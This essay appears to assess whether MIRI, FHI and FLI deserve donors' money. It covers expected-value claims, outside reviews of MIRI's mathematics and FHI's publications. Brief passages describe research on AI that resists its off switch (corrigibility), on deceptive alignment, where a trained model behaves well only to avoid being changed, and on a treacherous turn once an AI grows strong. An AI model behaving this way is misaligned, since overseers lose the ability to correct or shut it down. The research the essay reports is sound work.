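Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, closed the 2009 Singularity Summit with a rough calculation of the value of work on AI risk. The New Atlantis (2009), in unsympathetic live coverage of the talk, reported that she put the risk at 7% and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, and ended by calling for funding for AI research and the institute. Critics later quoted her as promising that every dollar donated to MIRI would save eight lives.

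The original wording was slightly different. A commenter under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), as MIRI was then called, quoted the transcript: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." The number is right, though the sentence doesn't name the institute. Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said the bargain seemed robust. Salamon later stopped claiming it was robust and lowered the estimate, while still thinking it high. Another commenter said he would give his money to the institute if the figure was true, so calculations like this could plausibly bring in donations.

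A 7% chance of losing 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives. If each dollar saved eight lives, about $61 million would remove the whole danger. MIRI alone took in about $65 million from 2010 to 2024, and its president now puts the risk above 50%. Salamon may have meant only the next few dollars, which should do more good than later ones. Still, 7% is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. The doubtful part of the estimate is how much each dollar reduces the risk.

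### One sum, line by line

Participants in a rationality workshop published a similar calculation, with every input, in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They assumed that one researcher, chosen at random, would make the breakthrough to dangerous AI, and that humanity would survive if and only if that researcher took safety seriously. The plan was to persuade researchers to do so by publishing good papers.

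| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 10% |
| Researchers whom the papers would win over | 30% |
| Papers needed | 100 |
| Cost of each paper | $100,000 |
| People alive | 7 billion |

The papers would cost $10 million and cut the chance of extinction by 10% × 30%, or 3 percentage points:

0.03 ÷ $10,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar

3 × 10⁻⁹ × 7 × 10⁹ people = 21 lives per dollar

The post gives the answer as "a little over two", which is off by a factor of ten. Its author found even that figure suspiciously large, but couldn't find a thousandfold error, which is what it would take for AI safety not to be an extraordinary bargain.

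Commenters on the post raised several objections. Yudkowsky wrote that a researcher who worries about safety doesn't necessarily know how to build a safe AI, and that if that researcher gives up, the next team may destroy the world instead. Another commenter added that careless teams may well be faster. Researchers might also believe that safety matters without acting on it, and specialist journals might reject the papers. The author had already admitted that researchers might become careful without anyone paying for it. Another commenter said that the institute did not endorse the model.

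Each of these five doubts is a missing multiplication. If each one leaves a tenth of the benefit, the result is:

21 × (1/10)⁵ = 0.00021 lives per dollar, or about $4,800 a life

That is roughly the $5,000 a life that Pinker's malaria comparison implies. The bargain disappears without anyone having to deny that AI is dangerous.

Using Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives instead of the 7 billion living people raises the original estimate to 30 million lives per dollar, and the same five cuts still leave 300. The population figure then outweighs any reasonable doubt about the other inputs, whereas if the calculation counts only living people, the result depends on what a dollar achieves, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

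### Shrinking the estimate

Holden Karnofsky gave a general answer to such calculations in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He wrote that he had met numerous people who thought charities working against extinction must be the best ones at "any imaginable probability of success". He replied that a rough estimate deserves less weight than a careful one, just as most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5.

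A donor should therefore start from a prior, meaning what they would expect of a donation before seeing the charity's estimate, and move away from it only as far as the estimate is reliable. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The charity's estimate is *x*, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation *e*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for GiveWell:

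adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Say that donations do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A charity claims 1,000 units, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of 1,000:

(1/1 + 1,000/1,000,000) ÷ (1/1 + 1/1,000,000) = 1.001 ÷ 1.000001 ≈ 1.001

The donor expected 1 unit before hearing the claim and now expects 1.001. An equally rough claim of a million units would raise the donor's estimate only to 1.000001, so the mugger gains nothing by raising the stakes. If the error on the claim of 1,000 had a standard deviation of only 1, the donor would expect 500.5.

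This answers the mugger, but largely because of the prior it assumes. A standard deviation of 1 makes a donation worth 1,000 units practically impossible from the start, yet some ways of doing good are hundreds of times better than others. If the donor thinks in powers of ten instead, with a prior spread of a factor of ten and an error of a factor of 1,000, the central estimate rises from 1 to about 2. If the error is only a factor of ten, it rises to about 32. Karnofsky admitted that such priors are hard to justify formally, and he trusted his intuitions about these cases more than the formula.

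He also saw that if donors took such estimates literally, charities would have a reason to advertise enormous expected benefits and keep quiet about details that might lower them. That is a fair worry about any institute whose results nobody can observe.

Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, and he gave his reasons at length in a 2012 review. People close to MIRI also took the statistical problem seriously. According to Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, wrote an article on how to beat the "optimizer's curse". The curse is that when people compare many options using rough estimates, the one that looks best tends to be one they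 have overestimated.

Doubt about an analysis can raise the estimated danger. Bostrom pointed out that when an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe very low, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger, and most of the risk may come from that chance of error. He and Karnofsky can both be right, because doubt about a charity can still lower the estimated value of a gift to it.

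### False precision

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), like Grba, object to calculating with guessed probabilities. Their paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, lists FLI among the influential organisations in AI policy. They wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how AI affects people's rights. They argue that expected value works best with frequencies that people can observe, as with coin flips, whereas probabilities of AI catastrophe are opinions collected from experts. In their view, putting those opinions into a formula hides how little anyone knows and favours dangers that are easy to model over messier ones, such as rights abuses that weaken democracies until they can't cooperate against a real threat.

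The tenfold error in the workshop's calculation and Bostrom's much larger one support the critics, since neither argument depended on getting the number right. But if only observed frequencies counted, nobody could estimate the chance of a war between two countries that had never fought, and governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one. A government that spends nothing on AI risk because nobody can measure it is in effect acting on the opinion that the risk is low.

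### If extinction is likely

MIRI's leaders answer the mugging charge more simply by saying they don't think the chance is small. Yudkowsky refused to pay the mugger in 2007 and put humanity's chances of survival near zero in 2022. This view is an old one at MIRI. In another 2009 talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon said that practically any powerful intelligence not specifically designed otherwise was "likely to destroy us". A listener commenting on *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* made the opposite complaint to Evans's, that Yudkowsky treats possibilities as "inevitabilities".

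With a risk that high, the case for spending money to reduce it doesn't depend on counting future people. Even a 1% risk could be enough. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He calculates that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. People take a 1% chance of dying seriously in medicine and engineering, so this argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability.

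A donor choosing between charities has to look harder at the probability. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an effective altruist counted only people already alive and assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, which spending $1 billion a year would lower by a hundredth, to 0.99%. The average cost was $9,200 per year of life saved, much worse than saving a whole life from malaria for $5,000. If the risk is 50% and the same money still lowers it by a hundredth, to 49.5%, the cost falls to $184 per year of life, so the estimate of the risk alone can decide whether the donation is a poor buy or an excellent one.

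The effect of a gift remains uncertain even if the danger is great. A MIRI budget of $8 million that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at $1,000 each. Nobody knows whether MIRI achieves that, so Karnofsky's advice about rough estimates applies here. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, by a disillusioned member, called MIRI's effect impossible to estimate. It held up work on asteroids as the right way to study such a danger, since researchers there built telescopes to find the orbits, fired projectiles to learn what impacts do, and sent a probe to strike a comet.

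By calling extinction likely, MIRI also makes a case that counterarguments can defeat, whereas no counterargument can ever lower the probability enough to defeat Pascal's mugger. If MIRI's reasoning is wrong and the true risk is one in a million, the expected loss among people now alive is about 8,000 lives. That would justify some research, but not halting the development of advanced AI worldwide.

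## Has MIRI's research stood up to outside review?

Whether a donation to MIRI reduces the risk of extinction depends partly on the quality of MIRI's work, which was mostly research from 2013 until about 2022. Several outsiders have read some of that research closely and published their assessments.

### Karnofsky's objections

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained to LessWrong's readers why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit with what people want, and then either build such a system itself or give the theory to whoever built one.

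Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had a proof that its AI was friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the AI on. The proof might rest on a mistaken definition of safety, or the AI might have a false picture of the world that only showed up later. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, as was the case here.

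Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. It assumed that a very advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, but he argued that it could be a "tool" like Google Maps. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Since nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, some of the institute's work reminded him of "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use", and he thought it over 90% likely that its idea of friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out irrelevant or meaningless.

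The objection about tools has held up worst. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool does not make its mathematics safer. A systems administrator added that, at work, people soon let a program that answers questions reliably act on its answers, because that saves effort. AI companies have since done much the same with their chatbots.

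Karnofsky's doubts about a theory written in advance seem to have held up better. Companies train their systems instead of writing down a goal and proving theorems about it, so a theory of friendly goals has had little to apply to. MIRI now says that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, which is closer to Karnofsky's 90% estimate than to the institute's 2012 plan.

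Karnofsky later came to agree that AI is dangerous. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned, and that one was probably the difference between tools and agents. He dropped this guess after getting to know the experts. But he could accept the danger and still doubt that MIRI's research would help.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were at least as serious. In his post on the Singularity Institute, he wrote that he had read a very large share of its public arguments without finding a clear answer to his objections. He added that its best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its central worry. In his view, its staff believed they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it, and they often concluded that outsiders who rejected their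 arguments were less rational. He thought withholding money would do more for the institute's mission than giving it. He also credited its people with sincerely wanting to help the world and with caring more about being right than about being conventional or polite.

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director at the time, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and accepted many of the criticisms, especially those of the institute's past competence. When he took the job, he had phoned its advisers, and most said the institute had never asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky admitted, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". Nobody had checked the institute's bank accounts well enough to prevent the theft of 2009, but by the time of the post several people were checking them regularly. These repairs had begun before the post, so it was not the only reason for them. In 2013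 the institute left rationality training to a new organisation and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University so that it could concentrate on research.

### Six papers in fourteen years

MIRI's early research record was thin. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* reports a 2014 argument between the blog's author, Scott Alexander, and su3su2u1, an anonymous critic who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning. The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations since MIRI was founded. The critic said that most physics students publish that many papers by themselves in about half the time, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI and FHI cited MIRI's papers. The critic concluded that MIRI was "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization", a dig at Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story.

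Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI, replied that its main work until 2013 had been to spread an idea, and that this had worked. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave three pages to the possibility that success in AI might end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky. MIRI's researchers and associates included several people with doctorates in mathematics or computer science. No obvious journal existed for papers on what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

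The critic answered that famous supporters prove little. BlackLight Power, which claims to get energy from water in a way physicists consider impossible, had raised nearly $100 million and had prominent backers. The critic said that if Russell wanted to help MIRI, he could publish a good technical result with Yudkowsky.

Alexander concedes that the count is low and explains why. Success at spreading an idea doesn't show that the research behind it is good, and an organisation that calls itself a research institute can expect people to count its papers. The critic su3su2u1 found MIRI's work on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, "actually interesting" and thought it looked right, but complained that there was so little of it and that nobody had refereed it.

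### Twelve reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to determine whether MIRI's mathematics was good. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy. All came from its "Agent Foundations" programme, which studied how an idealised reasoner should work, and four were about assigning probabilities to statements that would take too long to prove.

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the papers. Its own four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also took part, and two of them read each paper. The fifth result, on logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

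They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research they might fund. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The whole output was comparable to what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years", and the advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

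The individual reports are more mixed than that sentence suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes high praise for a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They considered a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is acceptable. The new version must be able to check its own successor, and so on. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is an obstacle for a program that relies on such proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by using slightly stronger assumptions at each level, which allows any finite number of successive checks but not an endless series. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and found the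 paper exceptionally well written. But nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

The advisers who read the same paper doubted that it mattered, because they expected future AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb and learned patterns, not by proving theorems. One rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, though impressive as logic. The second thought it about as promising as other AI safety proposals they had seen, including those submitted to FLI.

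Reviewers were more critical of other papers. One wrote of MIRI's researchers, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". Another found gaps in the main proof of a paper on prediction with delayed feedback, but suspected that considerable effort would fix them.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted that the proof was lax, and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. He also said he agreed with nearly all of a review that found the same paper added very little to what was already known. He said MIRI deliberately looked for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning easy results on questions that other researchers had no reason to ask. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about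 whether basic research could change what kind of AI people build first.

MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Soares gave only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call the paper on delayed feedback good. If that prediction is right, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence against MIRI. But as a commenter on a MIRI fundraising post pointed out, sceptical donors have little reason to fund research whose value experts can't see without long conversations with the researchers. The commenter added that some of the people at Open Philanthropy who remained unconvinced had previously worked with MIRI.

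Open Philanthropy's advisers look right in hindsight on one point. They strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, every leading AI company uses deep learning to build its systems.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations". It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought one could argue for any yearly amount from zero to $1.5 million.

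Its reasons were only partly about the papers. Few people were qualified to judge them, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Its staff believed MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was discussing it, and had helped other useful people get started. They also wanted some researchers to concentrate on how the standard approaches might fail. Part of the money was meant to thank MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

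They also listed drawbacks. MIRI's people had little hands-on experience of machine learning, and they often communicated in an odd and undiplomatic way. This had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on alignment for fear of being associated with them, which was a considerable problem for an institute that wanted the world to take the subject seriously.

The commenter who had found the review so damaging bet Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no better. The commenter lost about a year later, in October 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced a much larger grant, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

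The main reason was one very positive review of the work on logical induction. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder's description of the unnamed reviewer as a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regards as outstanding. Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but that it had become more confident the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made other grants in the field.

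One enthusiastic expert is better than none, but how much better depends on how many the funder asked. Suppose that a mediocre result has a 10% chance of delighting any given expert, and that the experts judge independently. With ten of them, the chance that at least one is delighted is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Open Philanthropy had earlier looked for someone as eminent and as excited about MIRI's work, and found nobody. It didn't say how many people it asked about logical induction. The later grants are even weaker evidence. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million, but it listed its Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator rather than a technical specialist.

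### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor published "Logical Induction" in September 2016. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. The definition of π settles whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is 7, so the theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 for that claim, even though nobody has worked out the digit. A sensible person would say about 10%. The problem is to explain why 10% is a good answer and to find a method that gives such answers for every mathematical statement.

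The proposed solution is an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price acts as a probability. Each day a theorem prover produces some new proofs, and the market sets prices. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. They must be efficient, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

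A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. These include the gains and losses from every way the unsettled statements could still turn out, given the proofs so far. The market counts as a good reasoner, or "logical inductor", if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices a statement at $0.40 and its negation at $0.40 too. Exactly one of them is true, so a trader who buys a share in each pays $0.80 and is certain to collect $1:

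$1.00 − $0.80 = $0.20 profit a day

If the market repeated this mistake every day, the trader's profit would have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to make the two prices add up to $1.

A second trader can exploit bad guesses about π. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at $0.30, for digits that nobody has computed yet. The trader sells one share for each of 1,000 digits, and about 100 of them turn out to be 7s:

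1,000 × $0.30 − 100 × $1 = $200 profit

The trader keeps its possible loss small by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones. At a price of $0.10, it would collect $100 and pay out about $100, so it would gain nothing. If no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, the price must end up at $0.10. The sensible person's answer is good because nobody can make unlimited money by betting against it.

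"Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can run such a market. The program simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules make trades change smoothly as prices change, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies.

It also follows that the price of each statement settles over time, and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can list true and provable statements, the market comes to price them near $1 as they appear, even when the proofs take far longer to find. A statement that nobody can ever prove or disprove has a final price strictly between $0 and $1. The market can also accurately price statements about its own prices, which matters for an AI that has to reason about itself.

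The method is impractical as software. To set prices, it has to simulate a growing crowd of traders and consider a number of possible outcomes that can double with each additional statement. The theorems also describe only how prices behave eventually, with no limit on how long that takes, so the prices could be badly wrong for an impractically long time. One of the 2016 reviewers had raised this objection to an earlier MIRI paper, writing that a reasoner that behaves well in the limit might still be dangerous with finite resources, and it still applies to logical induction.

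Soares had answered a similar complaint by saying that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. No computer could run Solomonoff induction, the best existing theory of ideal prediction, so he considered even a hopelessly slow method progress. That is a reasonable defence of theoretical work. A shorter version of the paper passed peer review in 2017 for TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. But the result doesn't show how to give an AI good goals, and companies have built today's AI without it.

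### Off switches and decisions

In "Corrigibility", presented at a 2015 AAAI conference workshop, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and FHI's Stuart Armstrong asked how to build an AI that lets people switch it off with a button. An AI that scores points for finishing a task has a reason to keep people away from the button. Its designers could award it just enough points for shutting down that it would score the same whether or not anyone pressed the button. But then it would have no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in any new AI it builds. Soares and his colleagues found no complete solution.

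Yudkowsky thought such failures useful, since the next researcher would at least know that the obvious fix doesn't work. The field adopted the word "corrigibility", and Russell and colleagues at Berkeley took up the problem. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) showed that a machine unsure of what people want can have a reason to let them stop it. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published "Safely Interruptible Agents", on how to keep an AI system from learning to avoid interruptions. It appeared at UAI, a leading AI conference, as did a MIRI paper on how agents can learn to predict one another.

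MIRI's decision theory starts from cases like two copies of one program playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard causal decision theory recommends betrayal, because one copy's choice can't affect the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed "functional decision theory" in 2017, under which each copy should choose as if it were deciding what their shared program does, and so cooperate.

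A philosophy journal rejected "Functional Decision Theory," by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and one of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, later published his objections. But Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, and Andrew Critch published a theorem about cooperation between programs in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Few academic decision theorists have adopted MIRI's theory, but both journals are demanding and rarely publish nonsense.

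MIRI's most useful paper for people who work on real AI models may be "Risks from Learned Optimization", which Evan Hubinger and others, including Garrabrant, posted in 2019. They argued that training could produce a system that has its own goal and behaves well during training only because it expects to be changed otherwise. They called this "deceptive alignment", and AI companies now test their models for it. The publication list on Longterm Wiki gives no journal or conference for the paper, so it would not appear in a count of refereed articles.

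### Research behind closed doors

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. He worried that some of them might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to think without wondering whether each idea was fit to publish. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had already argued in 2016 that the advantage of working outside a university was freedom from "publish-or-perish incentives", and that it would be silly to recreate them.

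If MIRI was right about the danger, secrecy made some sense, because a discovery can't be taken back once labs know about it. But secrecy also took away outsiders' best way to catch mistakes at an institute that reviewers had just compared to an unsupervised student. This was a particular problem for donors, who had to take the value of the hidden work on trust.

The work did not pay off, and MIRI scaled back after Soares's admission of December 2020. Its yearly spending fell by about 30% between 2020 and 2022. In a comment under the 2025 appeal on the EA Forum, a MIRI employee described a research push of 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project for many people, built on a speculative idea. The employee called it "absolutely the right bet", but said it "resulted in (essentially) nothing". MIRI never published the idea, so outsiders can't judge whether it was worth trying.

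A prospective donor in the same discussion asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say how many hours they had taken and whether they were still going. The employee answered that MIRI published no full list because it wanted the freedom to try odd things with a small chance of success without justifying each one in detail, not because of fear. The employee added that people exaggerated how much MIRI had withheld out of fear, and that donors who preferred to buy "a specific known product" should give MIRI less.

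The donor pointed out that other charities whose plans change can still explain which projects succeeded and how they know. The employee then said that, in their own view, the Agent Foundations work and the book were each a "slam dunk" and the research push had failed. The employee couldn't offer any comparison that would help an outsider judge what MIRI would do next. This was candid, but the donor's complaint is fair. Open Philanthropy had spent months examining the Agent Foundations work and found most of it unimpressive.

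MIRI has since gone back to persuading people, as it did before 2013. For 2026 it has budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, but most of that research is about how governments could stop the race to superintelligence. It still supports a small amount of technical alignment work. The governance team has published a draft international agreement, taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and spoken to a United Nations scientific advisory board. MIRI reports that some people in government and think tanks call the team's work the best of its kind, but it doesn't name them. The draft agreement is public, however, so arms control experts can judge whether its inspections would work.

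### Is it pseudo-scholarship?

Moberger's test is whether researchers respond to reasons and evidence as they could and should. MIRI's published mathematics passes, because its definitions are exact enough for a stranger to find errors in the proofs, and when a reviewer did find some, MIRI corrected them. Logical induction is a genuine theorem about a real problem. MIRI also sent five results to critics chosen by a funder, predicted a poor reception, and then publicly agreed with much of the criticism, which someone faking research would be unlikely to do.

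The link between the mathematics and AI safety is weaker. One reviewer complained that a MIRI paper on probability didn't suggest it was about safety, and that the blog post announcing it didn't explain the connection. Soares did give reasons, but admitted that the choice of problems rested on mathematical intuitions that were hard to put into words. Proving an important theorem doesn't necessarily make AI safer, though a donor who heard only that MIRI had proved one might think it had.

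Moberger also warns against slipping from a modest claim to a dramatic one. A critic accused the employee in the fundraiser discussion of the reverse, defending the view that superintelligence would be hard to make safe when MIRI's actual position is that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The employee said the two views were compatible and also endorsed the book's position. The book argues openly for the stronger claim, so the charge of evasion is weak, even if some steps in its argument are wrong.

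MIRI does worst on its treatment of critics, though its record is mixed. Muehlhauser and Soares answered their critics patiently and granted many points. But Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute put disagreement down to other people's poor reasoning, and another critic made a similar complaint in the 2025 fundraiser discussion, writing that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI tend to meet criticism with rage and attempts to humiliate. That description comes from one hostile person, and the employee who replied stayed calm. If it is accurate, though, they make the kind of personal attacks that Moberger counts as a sign of carelessness, and these would do more damage now that MIRI's main job is to persuade people who disagree with it.

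## What have FHI and FLI produced?

FHI was part of a university, so it is fair to judge it like other academic groups, by its publications and what specialists thought of them. FLI mostly gives grants and runs campaigns, so the questions are whom it funded and whether what it told the public was accurate.

### FHI's books and papers

FHI began with a director and three salaried researchers. According to Sandberg, it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. The critic su3su2u1 counted six peer-reviewed papers from MIRI in fourteen years. This comparison somewhat overstates FHI's advantage, because its main early subject, the ethics of human enhancement, already had journals and referees. Sandberg concedes that FHI may have done a fair amount of this research just to satisfy its grants. One member complained on LessWrong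 that a shortage of private money forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots".

FHI turned to AI before it received large grants from people worried about AI, so those grants can't explain why it did, though they may well have kept it working on AI. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Until 2016 about 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that funds research on future problems, and another 20% came from the reinsurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed catastrophe models. FHI then received $1.8 million in FLI's 2015 grant round, and £1.6 million and £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and 2018.

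Some of FHI's best work is not about AI. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (2019), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, starts from the fact that our species has survived for about 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be:

(1 − 1/87,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000. People can only observe a past that they survived, which might bias the estimate, but the three researchers found it consistent with how long other mammal species last. Sandberg says the paper makes a strong case that the risk from human activity is higher. The paper can't establish that alone, because a low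 natural risk is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

"Probing the improbable" (2010), by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, works out the point that doubt about an analysis can raise the estimated danger. Suppose physicists put the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total is:

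0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

That is a thousand times the official figure. The reasoning is sound, but the second 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and someone who wants a frightening answer can guess higher.

FHI researchers also contributed to a 2021 paper in *Science*, led by Jan Brauner, that estimated how well measures such as closing schools had slowed the spread of Covid-19. The paper is serious epidemiology, but Sandberg also writes that it became one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the journal's history. If he means citations by other researchers, that is almost certainly wrong, since the most cited papers in *Science* have tens of thousands.

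Several groups grew out of FHI. Its largest team left Oxford in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI, and FHI's administrator became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Ough credits FHI's Owain Evans with helping to create a test that major developers still use to check whether language models tell the truth. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback that underlies the leading chatbots. Someone who rejects everything FHI wrote about extinction can still accept these as real contributions to the study of AI.

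### Surveys of AI researchers

FHI was also early to survey AI researchers systematically about what they expected, which was a sensible way to find out whether people outside its circle shared its worries. The first large survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, had a weak sample. They received 170 replies about when human-level AI would arrive, but 115 came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, one of them in Oxford, and people who attend an AGI conference probably already think AGI is possible. Only 29 replies came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in the field.

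Katja Grace, working with Evans and others, ran a better survey, published in 2018. They wrote to everyone who had presented a paper at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth, answered. The sample no longer depended on who chose to attend an event about AGI, although researchers interested in the subject may still have been more likely to reply. Sandberg, summarizing these surveys, says they show little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt such answers as forecasts.

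### What philosophers said about *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and philosophers have disputed its arguments in print ever since. Its argument that superintelligent AI could be dangerous rests largely on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom warned in the preface that many of the book's points were "probably wrong".

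John Searle, reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *The New York Review of Books* in 2014, objected that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so it makes no sense to fear that they will want to harm us. This doesn't refute the book's main argument. A chess program can take your queen without wanting to win, and a system that selects actions by how well they serve a goal could be dangerous without feeling anything about it.

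John Danaher made a more awkward objection in *Minds and Machines* in 2015. Bostrom had argued that an unfriendly AI might behave well while weak and turn on people once strong, so good behaviour in tests would not show that it was safe. Danaher compared this to the argument that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against a good God, because God may have reasons we can't see. Both arguments rule out evidence that would normally count against them. Danaher allowed that this might be a reason to reject Bostrom's position or a further reason to worry. Which it is depends partly on whether anyone can find evidence that a machine can't fake, for instance by inspecting its internal workings.

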